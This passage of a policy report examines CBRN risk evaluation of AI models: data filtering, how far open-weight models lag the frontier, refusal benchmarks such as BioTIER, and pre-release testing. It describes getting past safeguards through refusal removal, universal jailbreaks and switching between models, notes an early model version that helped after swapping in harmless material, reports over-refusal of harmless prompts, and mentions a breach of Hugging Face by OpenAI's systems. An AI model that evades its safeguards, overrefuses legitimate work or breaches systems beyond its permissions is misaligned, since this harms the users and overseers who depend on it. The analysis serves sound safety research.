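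The comparison in *Deep Ignorance* is better controlled. O'Brien and colleagues changed the data and kept the rest of the training as similar as possible, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models that may differ in other ways. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and fairly weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where guessing would give 25%. A much larger model might be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from general biology.

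Later experiments support strict filtering, although they use medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and word fragments about medicine, whereas earlier work had removed whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is somewhat reassuring, but the largest one tested was tiny compared with frontier models.

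*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training as well as filtering the data. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training text as one trained with filtering alone. Nobody has yet shown the same for real hazardous tasks in a model near the frontier. The outlook is less clear for biological AI models, where *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) found that further training may restore what filtering removed.

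Filtering also does little against an attacker who already has the information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous material if it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Another type of safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Testers should therefore give a filtered model access to search and relevant papers before they conclude that it is safe.

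The upper-bound argument can also fail if a developer filters hazardous biology out of its strongest model's training data. That model could then be less capable in this area than an older, weaker model trained on unfiltered data. A low score would be reassuring about the filtered model, but it would not set an upper bound on what the older one could do. The developer would have to test the strongest unfiltered model separately.

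## How soon do open-weight models reach the frontier's level?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best closed ones in general ability or hacking. There appears to be no published estimate for hazardous biology, so this section uses those figures as a proxy. The lag largely determines how useful a frontier test is as an early warning, because defenders lose their head start once anyone can download a model with the same ability.

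### Measuring the lag

Analysts measure the lag by counting back from the day a developer publishes an open-weight model's weights to the first day a closed model scored as high. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for major releases since May 2024, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

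If r is the date the weights came out, s is the model's score, and C(s) is the date a closed model first scored at least s, then

lag at release = r − C(s)

This looks back from the open-weight model. A government that has just learned that a closed model with score s is dangerous needs to look forward, to the date O(s) when an open-weight model first scores as high:

warning time = O(s) − C(s)

The warning time and the lag can differ a lot. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-5 scored 150.0 at its release on 7 August 2025. Kimi K2.6 appears to be the first open-weight model to pass that score, with 151.6 on 20 April 2026, so the warning time was 256 days. But closed models only reached 151.6 in November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag measured back from Kimi K2.6 is 153 days. The longer figure is the relevant one for early warning, but nobody can know it until the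 open-weight model arrives.

Estimates of the lag also depend on when two scores count as equal. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Turner's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* explains that Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of bootstrap samples, which are recalculations of the index on randomly resampled data. A model that is probably still slightly worse can therefore count as equal, which makes the estimated lag shorter than a direct comparison of scores would.

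All these methods measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Developers often have the model for weeks or months before then, so the lag from when the ability first existed is longer than the published figures.

### Why the estimates differ

The British and American government institutes have both measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5,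 released in November 2025.

The American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, but puts its general ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI has since measured hacking ability too, and lists the result with its other estimates in *Open-weight models*.

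| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models since January | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the leading American model | 175 days at release |
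| AISI, on models from early to autumn 2025 | Hacking | Leading models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI found a longer lag in general ability than in hacking, and Epoch AI found the reverse. The British institute's lag figures fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly. It would be unwise to estimate the lag in biology by adjusting the general lag by a month or two. The British institute says that its hacking results can't be used to draw inferences about other capabilities.

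Some of the disagreement comes from the use of different tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written itself. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test, against 78% for GPT-5.5. A model can seem closer to the frontier than it is if its developers tune it to a public test or let the test's questions get into its training data.

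Two methods can give very different answers even for a single closed model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Raschka calculated that it was 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that used different tests for each period, found that open-weight models matched GPT-4o only in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

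### What is known about biology

The closest figure to a biology-specific lag comes from SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which puts closed models "around 4 months" ahead of open-weight ones. SecureBio does not say how it got this number or whether it refers to biology, and the number is the same as Epoch AI's estimate for general ability. SecureBio could calculate a lag for biology by matching scores and release dates in its own biology index, as Epoch AI does for general ability.

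Other evidence covers biology. GPT-5.5 set a record virology score in April 2026, ahead of the leading open-weight models, but SecureBio did not state the margin. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. That lag is consistent with the general figures, but it is too vague to make them much more precise.

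In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a specially trained version of the model roughly equalled o3 on SecureBio's questions. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and gpt-oss on 5 August, so an open-weight model could match a leading closed model's biology scores 111 days after the closed model's release. But the same company built both models, and a rival might have taken longer.

Government institutes have published little that would help answer this question for CBRN. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. There also appear to be no public CBRN tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on Raschka's list. Lack of time is probably not the main obstacle, since UK AISI and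 CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it and four days before the weights were due.

In CAISI's general science tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and about four points below GPT-5.5. On olympiad-style science problems, it was four or five points behind both, roughly within the margin of error. Those gaps are much smaller than the one on CAISI's private software test. The science results suggest that if hazardous biology depends mostly on knowledge, open-weight models may be very close to the frontier. They may be further behind on long projects, where a model has to plan, use tools and detect its own mistakes.

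Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% in November. An open-weight model four months behind the frontier in virology would now score close to 59%, far above the human experts' 22%. Even if it were a year and a half behind, it would score around 44%, as o3 did in April 2025, so open-weight models have almost certainly passed the experts on this test.

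### The models that companies first treated as dangerous

Anthropic first applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. To determine when an open-weight model matched Opus 4 in biology, we would need scores on the same tests, but open-weight developers have rarely published such scores. This section therefore uses Epoch AI's general index.

Opus 4 scored 143.4 on that index. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking, released 64 days later on 25 July 2025, scored 145.8. That gap probably understates how long the catch-up took. The margins of error overlap, at about 140 to 150 for Opus 4 and 142 to 153 for the Qwen model, so Opus 4 may still have been ahead. The index may also undervalue Anthropic's models because of their uneven profile.

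GPT-5, which OpenAI also treated as High in biology, stayed ahead of open-weight models for 256 days, until April 2026. The two leads differ widely for models released less than three months apart, but the conclusion holds whichever is more typical. At the longest lag the British institute measured in 2025, ten months, an open-weight model would have matched Opus 4 by March 2026 and ChatGPT Agent by May. Unless open-weight models lag much further behind in biology than in general ability, anyone has been able to download a model of that standard for at least half a year.

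Neither company had shown that its model could really help a novice make a weapon, so an equally capable open-weight model might not either. But by the companies' cautious reasoning, the warning time for the lower threshold has run out.

The remaining head start mostly concerns novel weapons, and it may be short. Sixty-four days after Anthropic's close decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, a model closely related to Mythos, on Raschka's general index. If Kimi is also comparable in biology, it has abilities that Anthropic found hard to rule on.

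### Cheaper computing

Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find methods that need fewer calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, with about an eleventh of the computing by these estimates. Moonshot could therefore get close to the previous summer's frontier while staying below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

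Running a model gets cheaper too. In the British institute's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's level within a year. Someone can then run the model at home, where no company can see how it is used.

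In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more developers afford to train a model of a given standard. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, train a better model for the same money. As a result, an ability spreads to more developers, but the biggest spenders usually reach the next one first.

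A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose the leader spends R times as much on training as a follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of g every year. If spending stays constant, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

years = ln R / ln g

If the leader spends ten times as much as a follower, and a dollar buys three times as much effective computing each year, the follower needs 2.1 years to reach the leader's current level. By then the leader's money also goes ten times further, so its lead in effective computing is unchanged.

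Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large developers have a particular duty to test for new dangers and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for the same abilities to become common. This is probably the best argument for concentrating CBRN evaluations on frontier models. It supports testing them for early warning, but it doesn't show that weaker models are safe, because a leading developer's advantage protects people only if someone uses it for defence.

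The real lag is also much shorter than the 2.1 years in the example, because followers raise their own spending and can build on the leaders' work.

### Borrowing, theft and release

Developers behind the frontier can borrow published methods, and just knowing that something works can save them a lot of wasted effort. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining in detail how it trained the model. DeepSeek matched it with R1 after 130 days, by Raschka's count, and published its own method. A similar case in biology is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of how proteins and other molecules fit together. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that an open-source competitor appeared six months later.

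A developer can also use distillation, training its own model to imitate a stronger one's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

Training an open-weight model on a closed model's answers may transfer knowledge of hazardous biology less well than general reasoning. A closed model with good filters refuses the most dangerous questions, which leaves few answers on those topics to train on. Open-weight models may therefore lag further behind in biology than in coding. However, the new model may already have learned the hazardous facts from its other training data, and better reasoning would then help it use them.

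Theft could remove the lag. Anyone who copies a closed model's weights gets its full abilities at once, without the developer's external filters. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. That was a leak by someone with access, and the model was not dangerous by today's standards. A government or criminal group that stole a frontier model would have little reason to publish it, so the theft would not show up in any measured lag.

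The strongest open-weight models usually become available because their developers decide to release them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted partners evaluated the model's safety, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a pause is the last chance to find a problem while the developer can still withhold the weights.

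Because of this, the measured lag depends on business decisions as well as technical skill. Alibaba, for example, sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai also withheld the weights of their best models, the lag would grow within months, even though their engineers would be just as skilled.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should plan around this interval, which she called the adaptation buffer. It runs from the first appearance of a dangerous ability at the frontier to its wide availability. She argued that as costs fall, stopping an ability from spreading at all would take increasingly intrusive control over who may use computers for what, and that society would do better to use the buffer to make itself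 harder to attack. The British institute makes the same point about hacking and calls the lag "preparation time".

The idea has already been tested in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and at first gave it only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 was available with similar skills. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI gives a similar lag of six to seven months for the same model.

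Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have installed the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A buffer of five months was therefore useful, but some fixes still reached users too late. Software is also a favourable case, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day.

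Defences against biological weapons vary much more in speed. Within a few months, a company that sells synthetic DNA can start screening for newly worrying sequences, and a health ministry can brief hospitals and laboratories. Developers can also give defenders early access to their models. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, which Turner describes, offers the company's life-sciences model to vetted groups working on screening, detection and vaccines. In June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the company's philanthropic arm, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for defences in biology and three other areas.

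Other preparations take longer than the measured lag. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully trialled vaccine that December, which was very fast for a vaccine. Governments have since set a goal of 100 days. That would fit within a four-month buffer only if vaccine developers knew which pathogen to prepare for, and they can't learn which one an attacker will choose from a test showing that a model can help with virology. Stockpiling protective equipment and improving ventilation in public buildings take years.

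New rules can also be slow. In April 2024, the US government published a framework for screening DNA orders and gave the researchers it funds about a year to switch to compliant suppliers. In May 2025, the month Anthropic released Opus 4, a new administration ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

The time that defenders can really use is not quite the same as the lag:

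usable time = lag − time to detect the ability and warn people + time an attacker needs after the open-weight release

If the lag is four months and testers need one month to confirm a result and pass it on, three months remain before open-weight models catch up. An attacker would still have to obtain materials and a laboratory and learn to do the work, which could add months or more. This added delay is much longer in biology than in hacking, and longer still for nuclear weapons, where fissile material remains the main obstacle. But it offers little protection against attackers who already have a laboratory and lack only expertise.

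A buffer of two to seven months is therefore long enough for warnings, screening updates and early access for defenders, but too short for most of the measures that would limit a pandemic. Those measures have to begin before any model crosses the threshold. Governments can start them that early because virology scores have risen steadily for three years, which makes future scores roughly predictable. An alert level below the threshold, such as Google's, also gives more time if the company discloses when a model reaches it.

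Open-weight developers could lengthen the lag in biology without falling behind in other areas by keeping hazardous material out of their training data. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, notes that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* increased training compute by less than 1%. But every leading open-weight developer would have to filter its data, because a single unfiltered release from any of them would end the delay.

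## Is the most capable model also the riskiest?

A frontier model that refuses almost every dangerous request may add less risk than an open-weight model that is a few months behind but answers them all. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the nonprofit that evaluated GLM-5.2, said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", according to The Next Web. If so, developers test the best-protected models most carefully, while a more dangerous model may get hardly any testing.

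*Guardrails Under Test*, an article about a pilot benchmark from the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes a model's capability from its guardrails. Capability sets the upper limit on the help a model could give, and guardrails determine how much of that help a user gets. CBRN evaluations of frontier models mostly measure capability.

### Which safeguards survive a release

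UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that filters, monitoring and account bans require control over access to the model. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can apply these safeguards to every copy. Z.ai can still guard the version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and other companies that host the model can add filters, such as a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against written rules. But an attacker can run GLM-5.2 privately without a filter.

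An open-weight model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but UK AISI describes them as "often easily reversible". Tech Against Terrorism's pilot included two models with their refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of its requests. However, removing refusals can make a model less capable. *Deep Ignorance* found that leaving hazardous biology out of the training data is more durable, but the leading open-weight developers don't appear to do it thoroughly.

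An open-weight release is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall other people's copies. If someone discovers in 2028 that an open-weight model from 2026 is much better at hazardous biology than anyone realised, the developer can publish a warning and a safer successor, but the old model will still work. A mistaken release is therefore worse with an open-weight model than with an equally capable closed one.

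A model's size offers some protection against misuse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with enough servers could remove the model's refusals and sell access to the modified version.

### How often models refuse

The widest comparison of biological safeguards uses BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, which Marshall and colleagues ran on 52 models from 10 developers between April and July 2026. Of its 542 prompts, 398 are requests for information that models should withhold from the general public, and 144 are harmless questions that models should answer. Some of the harmless questions are deliberately close to dangerous subjects.

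Each model got each prompt ten times, with no follow-up questions. A request blocked by the developer's system counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the response contained the information the user had asked for. A warning followed by the information counted as an answer, and a vague reply without it counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed about 96% of the time.

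Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The best open-weight model, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, refused 47%. Four leading closed models were tested again on 2 July, and three of them had changed a lot within weeks.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused at first | On 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 95% | 95% |
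| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 41% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 28% | – |

According to SecureBio, Gemini improved because Google had added blocking outside the model. Google could do that for all its users at once, and Gemini still answered harmless questions as often as before. A company can also weaken its safeguards for all users at once, deliberately or by accident, so a good result in May might not hold in July.

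Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had strong safeguards, also refused about 24% of the harmless prompts, mostly those near the boundary with harmful ones, whereas most models refused under 2%. A legitimate virologist might reasonably switch to a more permissive model.

Marshall and colleagues also looked at what an attacker could get by trying several models, which they call "model shopping". One permissive open-weight model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five others raised the total only to 388. One company's strict policy therefore does little to keep this kind of information from someone willing to switch models.

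However, Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. Some of the most permissive models are old or small, and confidently stated mistakes could waste an attacker's time. The figures are therefore an upper bound on access to information and provide little evidence about uplift.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure the share of attackers that a safeguard stops. BioTIER includes no jailbreaks (deliberate attempts to get around refusals), which would lower the rates. But an attacker needs many answers, and repeated requests may attract the attention of the company's monitoring staff. That protection exists only for hosted models, and a set of separate questions can't measure it. For open-weight models, the published rate is close to a best case because it describes the model before anyone has tampered with it.

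### What evaluators found in GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is close to the model the objection describes, only a few months behind the frontier and much less likely to refuse requests. In SaferAI's evaluation, it refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web took these results from TechCrunch and gives no details of the biology tasks, so it is hard to judge how dangerous they were.

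CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai uses on its hosted service. The model answered sensitive biology questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. It was moderately resistant to publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. CAISI warned that these results measure only what users can get by prompting, and that anyone hosting the model can bypass its safeguards in other ways.

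SaferAI reported no refusals, whereas BioTIER recorded refusals on a third of prompts, probably because the requests were different. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building an attack. Its refusals may depend more on signs of bad intent than on the danger of the work. Tech Against Terrorism similarly found that compliance across 27 models ranged from 17% to 42% depending only on the reason the user gave.

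Governments have published little else about biological safeguards in Chinese open-weight models, and Britain appears not to have tested them. Political hesitation partly explains why so little has been published. A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

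### Frontier safeguards vary too

Some leading closed models have much weaker protections than others. GPT-5.6 Sol set records on several of SecureBio's biology knowledge tests in the summer of 2026, but it refused only 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the most cautious models. Even the four most cautious models answered some dangerous prompts, and over 40% of those were about a single subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt about that subject.

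SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how such a gap can appear in a new model. OpenAI relies on both refusals trained into the model and separate filters around it. To test the refusals, SecureBio used an early version with the biological filters switched off. Earlier OpenAI models tested without the filters had refused every request of one hazardous kind, but this version refused only 2.1% of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then helped, but SecureBio thought that help could still transfer to a harmful case.

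After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every such request even with the filters off. All the versions with OpenAI's full safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary customer would not have got this help even without the update. The model's own refusals matter because a jailbreak might get past the filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted scientists.

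OpenAI learned of the problem because an outside group tested the flagship before release, and it could fix the problem because it still controlled the model. If it had published the weights of the early version, users could have run the model without the outer layer, and OpenAI could not have repaired their copies. Testing only capability would have missed the problem, since the model's biology scores were about the same as its predecessor's.

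### Why the strongest model still needs testing

The objection does not account for why developers add safeguards. Filters are expensive and annoy customers who are wrongly refused, and developers accept these drawbacks largely because tests suggest that a model might be dangerous. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections than Claude Sonnet 4 because of test results. On BioTIER, Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts, while Sonnet 4 refused 28%.

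Those two models allow a rough comparison of capability and safeguards together. In Anthropic's uplift trials, people with Opus 4 scored about 150% higher than people with only the internet, and people with Sonnet 4 about 70% higher. Opus 4 answers a tenth of dangerous prompts, while Sonnet 4 answers 72%. If refusals reduce the help in proportion, the gains fall to about 15% for Opus 4 and 50% for Sonnet 4. By this measure, the weaker model was about three times as useful to an ordinary user with bad intentions.

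The calculation is crude, because people in the trials wrote plans and did not ask BioTIER's questions, and it ignores monitoring. The result also depends heavily on how often users can get past Opus 4's safeguards. If they succeeded a third of the time, the two models would be about equally useful, and anyone who could reliably get past the safeguards would be better off with Opus 4.

Safeguards do fail. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November report in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Juelich's examples are bombings and strikes on the power grid,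 which developers may guard against less closely than biological misuse, so they don't show that the same models would help with a biological weapon. But they are a reason not to assume that filters make a hosted model safe.

Frontier tests also give early warning of capabilities that people will soon be able to download without safeguards. These are good reasons to keep testing the frontier, but they don't justify neglecting other models. In 2025, Anthropic made its most capable model much safer but left a slightly weaker one answering most dangerous questions. War on the Rocks similarly complains that open models, though highly effective and freely available, generally get less scrutiny than the large laboratories' products.

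### Who would choose which model?

Which model is riskiest depends partly on who is seeking help. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Including distributors is useful because an attacker may never deal with the company that trained the model, and may instead use a version that someone else has altered or that a third party runs.

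An impulsive person with little technical skill will probably use whatever is already on their phone. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 different tools. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they had begun using AI years earlier. For opportunistic users, the safeguards on popular hosted chatbots matter a great deal, including those on cheap, non-frontier models.

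A more careful attacker has good reasons to prefer open weights. Some terrorism researchers doubt the more dramatic predictions about AI because, they argue, terrorists usually choose cheap, reliable and familiar tools over sophisticated ones. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of that reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. A model with its safeguards removed, running on private hardware, is cheap and easy to adapt, and it leaves no record that a company could pass to the police. That seems right for a group with some computing skill, but it is less convincing for a lone novice, who would have to set the model up and then notice its mistakes.

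A well-funded team trying to make a novel weapon would care more about quality. If only the best model can replace the rare expert the team lacks, a weaker but more permissive model won't be enough, and the team might try hard to jailbreak the frontier model, pose as legitimate scientists or steal the weights. It could also use an open-weight model for questions that would attract attention and a closed one for ordinary-looking technical work.

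So the objection is strongest for known weapons and novices. Both kinds of model may now be capable enough to pose a risk there, so which is riskier depends on their safeguards. For novel weapons, the most capable model could still be the riskiest despite its protections, at least until an open-weight model catches up. The same is probably true of chemical weapons, but BioTIER covers only biology, and SecureBio is still planning versions for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. For nuclear weapons, the choice of model matters much less because neither kind can supply fissile material.

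### Testing open weights before release

The main proposed remedy is to test open-weight models thoroughly before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that the company's promise to put an open-weight model through its Preparedness Framework could set an important precedent for other developers.

The test for an open-weight model would need to differ from the usual one for a closed model. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends checking how well a model's refusals resist removal, but it also says that no open-weight developer has publicly shown a convincing way to make them last. Until one does, testers should assume that an attacker will remove the refusals, and should measure what the model can do without them, both before and after further training in biology. The assessment then depends almost entirely on the model's capability. If experts can examine only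 two models closely, the strongest open-weight model is a better second choice than another closed model from a company whose flagship they have already tested.

The test also has to come early enough to change the release decision. A developer that finds a problem can retrain the model on filtered data, publish a less capable version, or offer the model only as a hosted service. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before publishing the weights. SecureBio took four days to produce its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 to finish, so 11 days is long enough for a warning but too short for a full assessment. Outside testers would also need the weights or the developer's help, because they usually can't remove a model's refusals or retrain it through a hosted service.

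A pause of a few weeks seems reasonable before a decision that nobody can reverse. Z.ai accepted a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company's concern was hacking. Z.ai was not obliged to wait, or to test the model's biology capabilities during the delay. Open models also have benefits, including for defence. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. Testing for a few catastrophic abilities would preserve most of those benefits, since most models could be released after a short delay.

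The European Union has the clearest legal power to require such tests. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers who publish their models' weights are still subject to the act's duties on systemic risk. But a model like Kimi K2.5, which appears to fall below the act's computing threshold, would be covered only if the Commission designated it individually, perhaps after its release. The Commission can fine a company or order a model off the European market, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

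American rules leave a larger gap. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test of their hacking abilities, but the resulting White House framework reportedly does not yet cover open models. The heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and would remain well below that threshold even if it doubled in 2026.

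China could require testing of the models that matter most here, since its companies publish most of the leading open-weight ones. Its current rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University, whom The Next Web cites. Chinese companies may also hesitate to give unreleased weights to a foreign government, and American companies would probably hesitate to give theirs to the Chinese government. Having each country's own institute run the tests, using agreed methods, would avoid that problem. The United States, Britain and eight other governments already share evaluation methods, but this doesn't oblige developers to wait for test results before releasing a model.

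Sites that host downloads could also require a published biology assessment before listing a very capable model, and *Guardrails Under Test* recommends extending legal obligations to companies that run open models for others. These measures would make models stripped of their safeguards harder to find and use, which might be enough to stop a novice. They would do less against a capable group, because a single site in a permissive country could keep offering the file, and people who had already downloaded it could pass it on.

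## Should a model be released because equally capable ones already exist?

A developer whose model is behind the frontier can argue that releasing it changes little, because anyone who wants that kind of help can already get it elsewhere. Unlike the upper-bound argument, which treats a weaker model as safe because a stronger one is, this argument can apply even when the models already available are unsafe. It is reasonable when attackers can already download a model at least as capable, but it doesn't show that the existing level of risk is acceptable, and that level can rise if developers repeatedly use the argument to justify releases.

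### The case for judging by marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that an open-weight model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. If a model accurately describes a dangerous pathogen but the same description is on a public website, the model adds little risk. A study showing only that the model knows the facts would therefore be weak evidence of marginal risk.

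They proposed that anyone assessing a possible misuse should work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The method does not always support release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, since attackers already had tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce. They also reviewed seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete, including one on biological weapons that described a threat but did not establish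 how much risk already existed or how much open models added.

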